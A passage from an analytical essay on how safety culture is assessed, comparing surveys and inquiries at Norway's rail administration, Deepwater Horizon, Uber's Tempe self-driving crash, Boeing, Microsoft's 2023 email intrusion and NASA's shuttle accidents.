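| Reporting of incidents | Employees rated it quite highly | Staff reported technical faults and other organisations' incidents, but not their own or colleagues' mistakes |
| State of safety | Managers scored questions containing the word "safety" very favourably | Many people took safety for granted |
| Change by 2011 | Scores were significantly higher on nearly every factor | Apart from some managers, most people struggled to give examples of changes in daily work |

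The employees who praised reporting were probably answering honestly, since a person who reports broken equipment every week can truthfully agree that people report problems. An interviewer could ask for an example and then ask what happens when the problem is somebody's mistake. Staff explained that reporting a colleague would be treating that person badly, and that they feared the consequences of reporting. A more specific statement, such as "people here report their own mistakes", might have revealed some of this, so the result is partly evidence against the questionnaire's wording rather than against questionnaires in general.

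The managers' questionnaire did contain a clue about culture. Questions about safety that avoided the word "safety" received significantly lower scores, and the answers varied more. The overall average did not show this difference. When DNV asked managers about it in workshops, a typical reply was that the word set off an "organisational reflex". But the questions without the word may also have covered harder subjects. DNV could have tested whether the word itself affected the scores by giving half the managers each question with the word and half without it.

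One interviewee said that with so many rules and procedures, "I cannot imagine that it is not safe". Another, asked what would cause Norway's next big rail accident, said it "must be something induced by nature". DNV concluded that the administration's basic assumptions were that its rules, procedures and barriers made it safe and that threats came mainly from outside.

As DNV was finishing the first interviews, a set of empty freight wagons rolled out of control from the Alnabru shunting yard down to Oslo's harbour, killing three people. The immediate cause was a simple misunderstanding, and several organisational problems contributed. Most of the interviews therefore took place before the accident, but the interviewers wrote their conclusions after it.

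Unlike BP's refineries, the administration took system safety more seriously than occupational safety. Staff were very reluctant to break rules they considered critical to train operations, but more willing to break those that protected individual workers.

By 2011 the administration had put every employee through a one-day safety workshop and worked especially hard on learning from incidents. Yet scores for organisational learning rose no more than other scores. DNV took the general rise as a response to greater attention from management, which is an improvement in climate rather than culture. Recorded incidents had also increased dramatically, mainly because the administration now combined reports from several sources in one database. Many of the new measures to get people to follow rules seemed to reflect the old assumption that the system was safe and careless workers caused the accidents.

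The response to one near miss was an encouraging exception. Two trains had nearly ended up heading towards each other on the same stretch of single track. Employees said that managers would once have reprimanded the train controller and done nothing more. This time people pointed out that the correct actions were scattered across several procedures and that the control room's equipment was poorly designed.

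Rolfsen concluded that nobody should study safety culture with questionnaires alone. Rolfsen worked for DNV, which sells safety culture assessments, and DNV's own staff decided which source to believe when questionnaires and interviews disagreed. They had also formed their hypothesis about the administration's view of safety very early, so they may have given more weight to answers that fitted it. Somebody could have made an independent check by listing known mistakes and counting how many were in the incident database. In DNV's favour, it refused to treat the better scores of 2011 as a change in culture, even though doing so would have flattered its client and its own work.

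### What workers on Deepwater Horizon said

Deepwater Horizon was a rig that BP leased from Transocean to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the well reached the rig and ignited, killing 11 people. Five weeks earlier, the risk-management company Lloyd's Register had asked the crew about safety.

Transocean had commissioned the review after four fatal accidents in its operations. Two inspectors visited the rig between 12 and 16 March and held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to Parker Waichman, a law firm relaying a New York Times report. The review therefore already went deeper than a questionnaire alone.

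The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes a summary of the review that described the rig as "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control. But Energy Voice, also citing the New York Times, reports that about 54 per cent of the rig's workers feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43 per cent across the four rigs in the review. Nearly 40 per cent of workers across the four rigs said company officials investigated past problems only to assign blame.

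The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) reported that "almost half" of the crew members questioned feared reprisals, and suggested that reporting safety violations should perhaps become mandatory. According to Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns*, Transocean had provided the favourable summary, while the New York Times quoted workers' comments from the full survey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes a version of the summary dated 2 July 2010, ten weeks after the explosion, so someone may have revised its wording with the accident in mind.

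Both sets of findings can be true. According to the summary itself, workers felt they had little influence at divisional or corporate level. A worker might trust a supervisor to replace a worn cable and still fear how the company would react to news of a costly mistake. But the overall verdict of "relatively strong" gave more weight to that trust than to the fear.

The company's behaviour affected the risk of a major accident at least as much as the supervisors' did, because problems such as postponed maintenance were often beyond the crew's control. The survey, as quoted in the New York Times (Urbina, 2010), recorded a belief that drilling took precedence over planned maintenance. One worker said that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock, adding, "We can only work around so much." A separate equipment assessment found that important parts of the blowout preventer, which is meant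 to seal a well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000. The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports that guidelines called for a full inspection every three to five years.

The survey therefore recorded warning signs, but whoever wrote the summary played them down. The crew also reported feeling good about safety on the rig, but they judged it by lost-time incidents, meaning injuries that keep someone off work. A Transocean spokesperson claimed seven consecutive years without a lost-time incident, according to *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*, a blog post by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International. BP's refineries had already shown that a good injury record offers little reassurance about major accidents.

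The inspectors also questioned only Transocean's staff, who made up 79 of the 126 people on board on the day of the explosion. BP had designed the well, and the contractor Halliburton had designed the cement to seal it. Transocean's workers could not have told Lloyd's Register what BP's and Halliburton's engineers took for granted.

It is less clear that attention to the workers' fears would have prevented the blowout. On the last day, the people running the well tested it by reducing the pressure inside to see whether it would build up again. It did, which meant that the well had failed the test, but they concluded that it had passed. This looks more like a mistaken belief than a fear of speaking up. Fear may have contributed indirectly by discouraging people from reporting earlier mistakes that others could have learned from.

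The complaints about maintenance are easier to connect to the accident. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) reports that managers put off maintenance on part of the blowout preventer after an earlier well-control problem on 8 March. A senior manager who read the workers' comments in early April would have had good reason to examine maintenance and ask how the company treated people who brought bad news, but could not have known that this well was about to blow out.

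### Whether investigators always find a bad culture

After an accident, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias), and they judge a decision more harshly if it turned out badly (outcome bias). An email joking about a shortcut seems reckless after 11 deaths, but nobody would notice the same email on a rig that had never had an accident. Sceptics can therefore argue that inquiries into disasters will always find a bad culture. If so, when a favourable survey conflicts with a damning inquiry, the inquiry may be wrong.

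A calculation with invented numbers shows that this is a serious objection. Suppose investigators look for ten warning signs, such as cancelled meetings, overdue maintenance and ignored complaints, and each occurs independently in 30 per cent of ordinary workplaces. About 97 per cent of ordinary workplaces would then have at least one sign, and 62 per cent three or more. Investigators who find three signs after an accident have therefore learned little about its cause unless they know how common those signs are elsewhere.

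The rescue of Snorre A also shows how much an outcome can influence judgement. Company rules supported a full evacuation, but the platform manager kept 35 people on board, and the crew broke several safety regulations to regain control of the well. Because the crew succeeded, Wackers and Coeckelbergh praise its imagination. If a spark had ignited the gas, an inquiry might well have cited the same decisions as proof that the crew had no respect for rules.

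Lloyd's Register recorded the fear of reprisals in March 2010, while Deepwater Horizon was still drilling. The British safety regulator had inspected four other Transocean rigs, in the North Sea, in 2009. SHP Online's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that the regulator found strengths in training and communication, but also an organisational culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". Transocean replied that the regulator's report confirmed the company's commitment to a culture "based on trust and respect", according to Process Engineering's *Spotlight on safety*. The North Sea rigs had different crews, so these findings don't describe Deepwater Horizon, but they resemble what workers in the Gulf told Lloyd's Register. Both sets of findings predate the explosion, so hindsight can't explain them, though it may have influenced which passages journalists quoted afterwards.

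People who know that an accident happened do not always find a bad culture. After the Macondo blowout, an expert commissioned by BP concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture", citing its efforts to learn from incidents. The expert wrote this for a court case against BP, so the company had an interest in the conclusion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that the assessment had not examined whether BP followed its risk policies at Macondo, and found that the cultures of BP and Transocean had not promoted process safety. Both sides knew about the 11 deaths, so their disagreement must come from something else, such as their interests or the evidence they considered.

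Naming culture as a cause can do harm even if the culture was bad. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), which examines the Norwegian petroleum industry, warns that investigators who attribute behaviour to culture may stop looking for its causes too early. If they call widespread rule-breaking "poor HSE culture" (health, safety and environment), companies may respond mainly by enforcing the rules, and so may never find out that their procedures are impossible to follow.

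Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by examining earlier events whose handling could have been criticised at the time. One such event was the "kick" at the Macondo well on 8 March, when fluid from the surrounding rock entered the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticises the investigation of the kick for focusing on technical matters and neglecting human and organisational causes. An outsider could have made the same criticism in March, without knowing that the well would blow out in April.

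A stricter method would be to collect records from several similar platforms, only one of which later had an accident, and remove everything written from the day of the accident onward. Readers who didn't know which platform had the accident would then judge the culture of each. If they couldn't identify it, its culture was probably no worse than the others', or the records didn't reveal the difference. Official inquiries seldom have the time for this, and their job is usually to explain a single accident.

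The choice of cases also creates a bias against surveys. Researchers took an interest in the surveys at Snorre and on Deepwater Horizon because something went wrong afterwards, and hardly anyone writes about a favourable survey followed by years of safe work. Suppose 1,000 workplaces conduct surveys, with favourable results at 800 and poor results at 200. Over the next few years, five workplaces in each group have a major accident. Half of the accidents would follow a favourable survey, and each of those could become a case study in how surveys fail. Yet the accident rate would be 2.5 per cent after a poor result and about 0.6 per cent after a favourable one, a fourfold difference that would make the survey well worth conducting.

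## Official inquiries into Uber, Boeing and Microsoft

Official investigators have blamed culture for failures at technology companies as well as on oil rigs. Three American inquiries examined a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car, safety management at Boeing, and an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In all three, investigators criticised the company's culture, but they used the word to mean different things. Their evidence was mainly about missing structures at Uber, staff perceptions at Boeing, and management decisions at Microsoft.

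### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. With each change it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

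The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe. They relied instead on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

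The investigators studied vehicle data, video, phone records and company policies, and interviewed the operator, her supervisor and other operators. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also listed three contributing failings at Uber, which they described as "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture": poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

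Several decisions supported this finding. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. This let the company run more test vehicles, and a new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the car's radar might interfere with the radar Uber had added.

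Uber's managers knew about some of the dangers. They used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, but the software could not anticipate jaywalking. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine, but still checked the recordings only occasionally.

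Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB defined safety culture as values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies, but its evidence was mostly about departments, policies and supervision. That evidence supports the conclusion that Uber lacked basic structures and, in practice, put more testing ahead of closer supervision, but it provides much less insight into what people at Uber took for granted.

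The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, came closer to describing an assumption when he argued in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. His explanation would fit Schein's account of how repeated success turns a proposal into an assumption, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But Landsberg inferred that explanation from the decision and cited no manager who had reasoned that way.

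### The expert panel on Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then required an expert review of how Boeing manages safety, including how it uses powers delegated by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act independently of the company.

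The panel first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven staff surveys and over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member.

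The panel described a "disconnect" between how senior managers and other employees saw Boeing's safety culture. It also found that Boeing had implemented the elements of a good safety culture inadequately and confusingly. It wrote that the documents, survey responses and interviews provided no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's own descriptions.

Boeing executives could list many reforms, which the company called its "safety journey". Many employees could not explain what the reforms were for, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted that the changes would last. Boeing wanted employees to report concerns through an online portal called Speak Up, but they distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers received.

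Employees had practical reasons to be cautious about reporting. The manager who set their pay and handled discipline might also have to investigate a safety report from their team. Some unit members said their bosses had treated them differently, or given them assignments they had not asked for, after they raised concerns about interference. Senior managers, who had launched the portal, may not have known about any of this.

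Boeing and two trade unions had carried out the seven surveys, and the panel did not conduct one of its own. A team from the panel sorted the answers into positive and negative and looked for nuances in what people had written. The panel used the union surveys together with its interviews to support particular findings, such as employees' poor knowledge of the safety programme. The interviews provided most of the detail about why people avoided the reporting channels.

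The report gives no survey scores, and non-disclosure agreements prevented the panel from publishing Boeing's proprietary information, so readers can't tell how much managers' and staff's answers differed. Some gap between executives and front-line workers is normal, as the National Academies' report on offshore oil noted. If Boeing's managers averaged 4.3 on a five-point scale and its mechanics 3.6, the difference would be worrying only if it was larger than the gap at comparable manufacturers.

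The interviews may also have understated employees' fears. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought staff saw the exercise as an audit. Employees in that position are more likely to withhold complaints than to invent them.

Most of the panel's findings are about climate, because they describe whether people trusted the reporting system, expected retaliation or believed the reforms would last. Others are only about vocabulary. The panel used a model by the psychologist James Reason, which divides a good safety culture into reporting, just, flexible, learning and informed cultures, and asked whether employees recognised these ideas in their work. A mechanic who reports every loose bolt may never have heard of a "just culture", in which people can admit honest mistakes without fear of punishment. The panel partly allowed for this by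 advising Boeing to describe safety culture in the terms each group of workers uses.

Older documents offer the best clue to a basic assumption at Boeing. In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers about requiring a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across a company. Boeing replied that it expected little safety benefit and that its "first and foremost concern" was that new rules might disrupt the effective systems it already had. Fourteen years later, after two fatal crashes, Boeing employees told the panel that the new system was not supposed to disrupt existing safety programmes.

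The belief that Boeing's established ways of keeping aircraft safe are sound has survived under several chief executives, so it may well be an assumption. It may also be a considered policy, since replacing procedures that have worked for decades carries its own risks. One way to find out would be to propose abolishing an old procedure and see whether managers argue about the merits or find the suggestion absurd.

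### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a body of government and industry experts, investigated the attack. Its report covers security culture, the equivalent of safety culture for threats from attackers.

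The hackers who broke into Microsoft Exchange Online in 2023 had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to certify that somebody has logged in. Anyone who holds such a key can forge that certification. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. Because of a separate flaw, it also opened the accounts of companies and government departments. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, which relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but nine months later it still didn't know.

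The board gathered evidence from 20 organisations and individual experts, including Microsoft and its main competitors, but cited no survey of Microsoft's staff. It concluded that the company's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also wrote that a series of the company's decisions pointed to a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management.

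One of these decisions was to stop replacing old keys for consumer accounts altogether. Microsoft had been replacing them by hand, and in 2021 the process contributed to a major outage. When the company stopped, it had no automatic process to take over and no alert to warn staff that a key was getting old. Microsoft had still not fixed the problem two years later, which is harder to defend than pausing after an outage. The service stayed up, but the old keys were a security risk that customers couldn't see.

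Microsoft was also slow to correct its public account of the attack. In September 2023 it published a blog post giving a probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. Soon afterwards it realised it had no evidence for an essential part of that explanation. It told the board so in November, but called the errors "not material" and corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Meanwhile, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found and closed the gap. Microsoft had months to decide, so the delay is better evidence of its priorities than a mistake made during the attack would be.

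The Cyber Safety Review Board gave seven reasons for its verdict on Microsoft's culture, and some are better evidence than others. The first, the series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed, comes close to restating what went wrong. The last, the importance of Microsoft's products to national security and the economy, is a good reason to demand high standards but isn't evidence of how the company behaves. The comparison with competitors is more useful. The board found that after hackers attacked login systems at Google and other companies in 2009, the other major cloud providers redesigned their systems to deal with this threat.

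The board also quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all staff that, when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". It concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". The email shows what Microsoft espoused in 2002, but engineers at the time may not have taken it for granted. The board therefore had stronger evidence about recent decisions than about a decline from an earlier culture.

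The table sorts the three inquiries' findings. The last column contains inferences from the evidence, since none of the inquiries tested for assumptions directly.

| Company | Missing or weak structures | Perceptions of staff | Assumption the evidence hints at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager | Little evidence | A system that has worked this well needs less watching |
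| Boeing | Confusing reporting channels; managers might investigate reports from their own teams | Distrust of anonymity, fear of retaliation, doubts that reforms would last | Established safety methods are sound and should be left alone |
| Microsoft | No automatic replacement of consumer keys; no alert for old ones | No survey cited | An outage is a worse problem than an old key |

### What the companies changed

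Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It started again nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car again carried two operators. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor. Uber left the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

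These measures can prevent another such crash regardless of what people at Uber believe. Uber's organisational changes had a better chance of affecting culture. The company created a safety department, hired experienced people to lead it, and moved operator training there from the operations department. It also let any employee in the unit ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. Recruitment is one of Schein's primary embedding mechanisms, but its effect would depend on what happened when the new safety managers disagreed with the developers about a test.

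The NTSB judged that the changes had begun to address the deficiencies and saw a shift in Uber's approach to safety culture. It reached this view within 20 months of the crash, based largely on new policies, staff and equipment. Uber expected to complete its safety management system in about 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. The sale came too early to tell whether the planned reforms would change assumptions at Uber.

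Boeing had made most of its changes before the panel arrived. In 2019 its directors set up a permanent safety committee, the company launched Speak Up, and it announced that all engineers would report to the chief engineer. In 2021 it separated the management of the unit members from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the unit members an ombudsperson. Boeing required all employees to take training on the safety management system. It could report how many had completed the training, but the measures it showed the panel did not cover what they had learned.

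Executive pay at Boeing changed only slightly. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of executives' annual incentive award for 2022, or roughly $43,000 of a $1 million award. An executive who delayed deliveries to fix a safety problem might lose more than that through the other measures, although Boeing had also made it possible to take back executives' incentive pay after serious safety violations.

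Boeing's restructuring was not fully in effect by February 2024. The panel found that it had reduced the opportunities to interfere with unit members, but some of the unit's engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing gave the panel no figures to show whether its measures to protect unit members' judgement were working. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns about organisations that manage risk as an end in itself, without checking that doing so reduces any risk. A company that counts completed courses and new committees could easily make this mistake.

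On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused door opening, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Boeing factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded opening it. In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA for not dealing effectively with repeated problems of this kind.

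This probable cause consists of specific management failures and does not include culture. It still reflects badly on the reforms, because recording such jobs is the kind of routine that a working safety management system should protect. The FAA had accepted Boeing's system three years earlier.

A smaller case is better evidence of priorities. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had determined did not comply with the applicable standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. This is one allegation among many thousands of approvals, but it describes the kind of pressure that Boeing's 2021 restructuring was meant to prevent.

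In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA says that it agrees with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which are for Boeing alone, and is tracking the completion of each. Some of them, such as clearer explanations of the reporting channels and prompt replies to people who use them, could improve the climate within months. Another, to make investigations independent enough for staff to trust, could have a deeper effect because it would change what happens to people who report. Marking any of these recommendations as complete would show only that Boeing had introduced a new procedure.

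The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with deadlines and hold senior leaders to it. It also suggested that the company put security improvements ahead of new features until it had made substantial progress. The second proposal would test Microsoft's priorities, because customers and investors would notice slower development of new features.

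In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its senior leaders' pay to its security plans. The instruction is much like the one Gates gave in 2002, so by itself it would probably affect climate more than culture. The pay link could change culture more, depending on how much pay is at stake and whether any leader ever loses it. The review board could not follow up, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

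### Whether "poor culture" explains anything

Critics can argue that investigators who blame culture are using circular reasoning. The investigators see that a company made dangerous decisions, infer that its culture was poor, and then use the poor culture to explain the decisions. If the decisions are the only evidence of a poor culture, the explanation adds nothing to what was already known.

In its Uber report, the NTSB treated poor risk assessment and oversight both as evidence of an inadequate safety culture and as effects of it. It wrote that the culture was "exhibited by" a lack of risk assessment, of oversight of operators and of staff with a background in safety management. Elsewhere it called the poor risk assessment and oversight consequences of that culture.

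*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a related confusion in machine learning, where researchers mistake the features that define a category for causes and effects. If having no safety department is part of what "inadequate safety culture" means, then the culture can't also be the reason there was no department. Uber may have lacked one because someone wanted to save money, or because the unit was only three years old and nobody had thought of it. These explanations call for different remedies, and blaming "culture" doesn't help anyone choose between them.

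The missing structures may be enough to explain the death in the Uber case. A second operator, regular checks of the videos or the Volvo's own automatic braking might each have prevented it, whatever people in the unit assumed about danger. Investigators could have made nearly all the same recommendations without using the word "culture".

Missing structures are a weaker explanation for Boeing, which had many of those that Uber lacked. It had a safety office, a reporting portal, an ombudsperson and a safety management system that met the FAA's requirements, but many employees still didn't trust or use them. They may have been acting on an assumption about what happens to people who speak up. They may also have known exactly who set their pay, which would be another structural explanation. Independent investigations would help to separate the two. If employees still avoided the portal years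 after their managers had lost any part in handling reports, that would suggest an assumption that had outlasted the arrangement that first justified it.

Economic pressure is another rival explanation. Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's suppression of safety work on the 737 MAX to business pressure. If any manufacturer would have done the same with a competitor so close behind, Boeing's culture adds little to the explanation. But if others kept up their safety work under similar pressure, culture could reasonably explain the difference.

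To answer the charge of circularity, investigators need evidence of culture that doesn't come from the failure itself, such as evidence from parts of the company that had nothing to do with it. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after any crash, but the Tempe operator never took one, even after the crash. The NTSB cited the missing tests although it found that impairment of the operator played no part in the death. They are useful evidence that Uber neglected its own rules more generally. That evidence is weaker because investigators looked for it only after someone had died, and didn't report how often other young companies neglect such rules.

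Comparisons with competitors help with that problem. Comparing Uber with Cruise, and Microsoft with other cloud providers, shows without relying on hindsight that a safer practice was feasible and that another company had chosen it. One practice is still a small sample, though, and a competitor may have had reasons other than its culture for adopting it. Google, for instance, had been a victim of the 2009 attacks, so its managers didn't need an unusually good culture to take the threat seriously.

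The Boeing panel began work ten months before the door plug came off, so the accident could not have influenced its early questions about reporting and retaliation. But it published its report about seven weeks after the accident, and acknowledged that quality problems which became public during its work had "amplified" its concerns. The panel concentrated on reporting channels and unit members, and did not predict that factory workers would remove parts without recording it, so its findings are consistent with this accident but would also have been consistent with many others.

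The same care is necessary when a reformed company fails again. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft SharePoint on servers that customers ran themselves. The attack doesn't prove that Microsoft's culture hasn't changed, since that would again mean inferring culture from failure. Better evidence would be a record of the releases Microsoft postponed for security reasons before and after May 2024, including those where nothing went wrong.

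A regulator could properly test the idea of a poor culture by applying Guldenmund's method of advance prediction to several manufacturers at once. The same team would assess every company and write down which rules it expected employees to bypass, and when. It might predict, for example, that mechanics at one factory would fail to record a removed part whenever an aircraft was late. Inspectors who hadn't seen the predictions would then check the records at every company. If they found lapses mainly where the team had expected them, the team would have diagnosed a poor culture before anyone got hurt.

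## NASA's attempt to change its culture after the Columbia accident

Few organisations have had their culture examined as often as NASA. Official investigators studied it after two space shuttles were lost. A consultancy then surveyed NASA's staff and tried to change how its managers behaved, and in 2026 NASA published an investigation of a dangerous test flight. These studies span 40 years, long enough to examine whether old habits survived changes of leaders, procedures and spacecraft.

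### How NASA came to accept a known fault

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the rocket boosters, past the rubber O-ring meant to seal it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the joint had malfunctioned on earlier flights. Neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had tested it well enough to learn why, and managers at both had come to see the fault as an acceptable risk.

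The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how this happened and published her account in 1996. The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. When gas eroded a ring on an early flight, they recognised this as a departure from the design and analysed it. They judged the risk acceptable because the shuttle had returned safely and a second ring sat behind the first. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them. When they found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the design allowed for none.

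Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, and they mostly followed NASA's own rules for accepting risks. The process is hard to stop because nobody does anything plainly wrong at any point. The process also fits Schein's account of how assumptions form.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, found that NASA had required its contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. This habit would also reappear.

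NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster and fly again. It also appointed new directors at three space centres, moved control of the shuttle programme to its Washington headquarters and set up a safety office there. But it did not give that office direct authority over all safety work, as the commission had recommended. Government auditors pointed out in 1990 that the safety offices at the space centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check.

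### What the Columbia board found

When Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and NASA had tolerated it without enough engineering analysis to justify doing so.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture for the accident as much as the foam. It defined culture much as Schein does and noted that a culture can survive reorganisations and the departure of key staff. It found that by 2003 several problems from the time of Challenger had returned, including schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly.

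The board also found a wide gap between NASA's espoused values and its practice. In briefings, NASA described a cautious organisation in which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but this picture "did not reflect reality" (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003). Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

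Hindsight may have influenced the investigators, who knew how Columbia's flight had ended, but they could also cite reviews from before the accident. In 1999 an independent team had warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risks, and that bad news from the shop floor was not reaching managers. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a mission.

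The earlier reviews show that people could see the problems before the accident, but not that culture caused them. The shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes they oversaw. They may have stayed silent more because of who funded them than because of shared assumptions. The board blamed both structure and culture, and had no way to separate their effects.

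BST suspected that part of the trouble was NASA's habit of treating every problem as a project. When a project ends, everyone moves on, and an agency that finishes a list of recommended projects may believe it has dealt with the underlying problems. BST wrote that "one might speculate" that this was a reason why improvements in safety climate after Challenger never became part of the culture. The idea is plausible, but BST cited no survey from the years after Challenger, so its report does not show how much the climate had improved or when it slipped back.

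### BST's survey of 2004

In February 2004 NASA headquarters emailed staff a link to BST's anonymous questionnaire. Among NASA's own employees, 45.2 per cent responded. They rated statements from 1 to 5, and the statements were grouped into 11 scales, each covering one aspect of working life. BST compared NASA's averages with those of 222 other organisations, including manufacturers, builders and transport companies. The percentiles below give the share of those organisations that scored lower than NASA.

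| Scale | What it measures | NASA's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching others | Whether workers will speak up to a colleague | 98 |
| Reporting | Whether employees report incidents and deviations | 97 |
| Workgroup relations | How colleagues treat one another | 92 |
| Teamwork | How well work groups function | 88 |
| Social efficacy | Whether workers can argue a position to their peers | 88 |
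| Leader–member exchange | Working relationships with supervisors | 83 |
| Safety climate | How much the organisation values safety | 78 |
| Procedural justice | Fairness of first-level supervisors | 77 |
| Management credibility | Management's judgement, honesty and consistency | 77 |
| Upward communication | How much and how well people communicate with superiors about safety | 62 |
| Perceived organisational support | The organisation's concern for its employees | 46 |

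People at NASA were unusually willing to challenge a colleague, but much closer to average in raising concerns with their superiors. Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) reports that BST found messages stopped at branch managers, one level above line supervisors. The astronaut James Wetherbee, who was helping to oversee the reforms, said people feared "being rendered ineffective" and being moved to another job, which at NASA felt like being fired.

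The percentiles are useful for finding relative weaknesses that the averages alone can hide. Employees gave upward communication an average of about 3.8, well above the 3.33 for management credibility, but upward communication had the lower percentile because other organisations scored higher on it than on management credibility.

However, a high percentile doesn't show that a score is good enough for spaceflight. The organisations in the comparison had an interest in improving safety, but safety failures at most of them could not destroy a spacecraft. BST wanted NASA to score above 4.5 on the scales where NASA was strongest, but NASA's averages on those scales were between 3.60 and 4.09.

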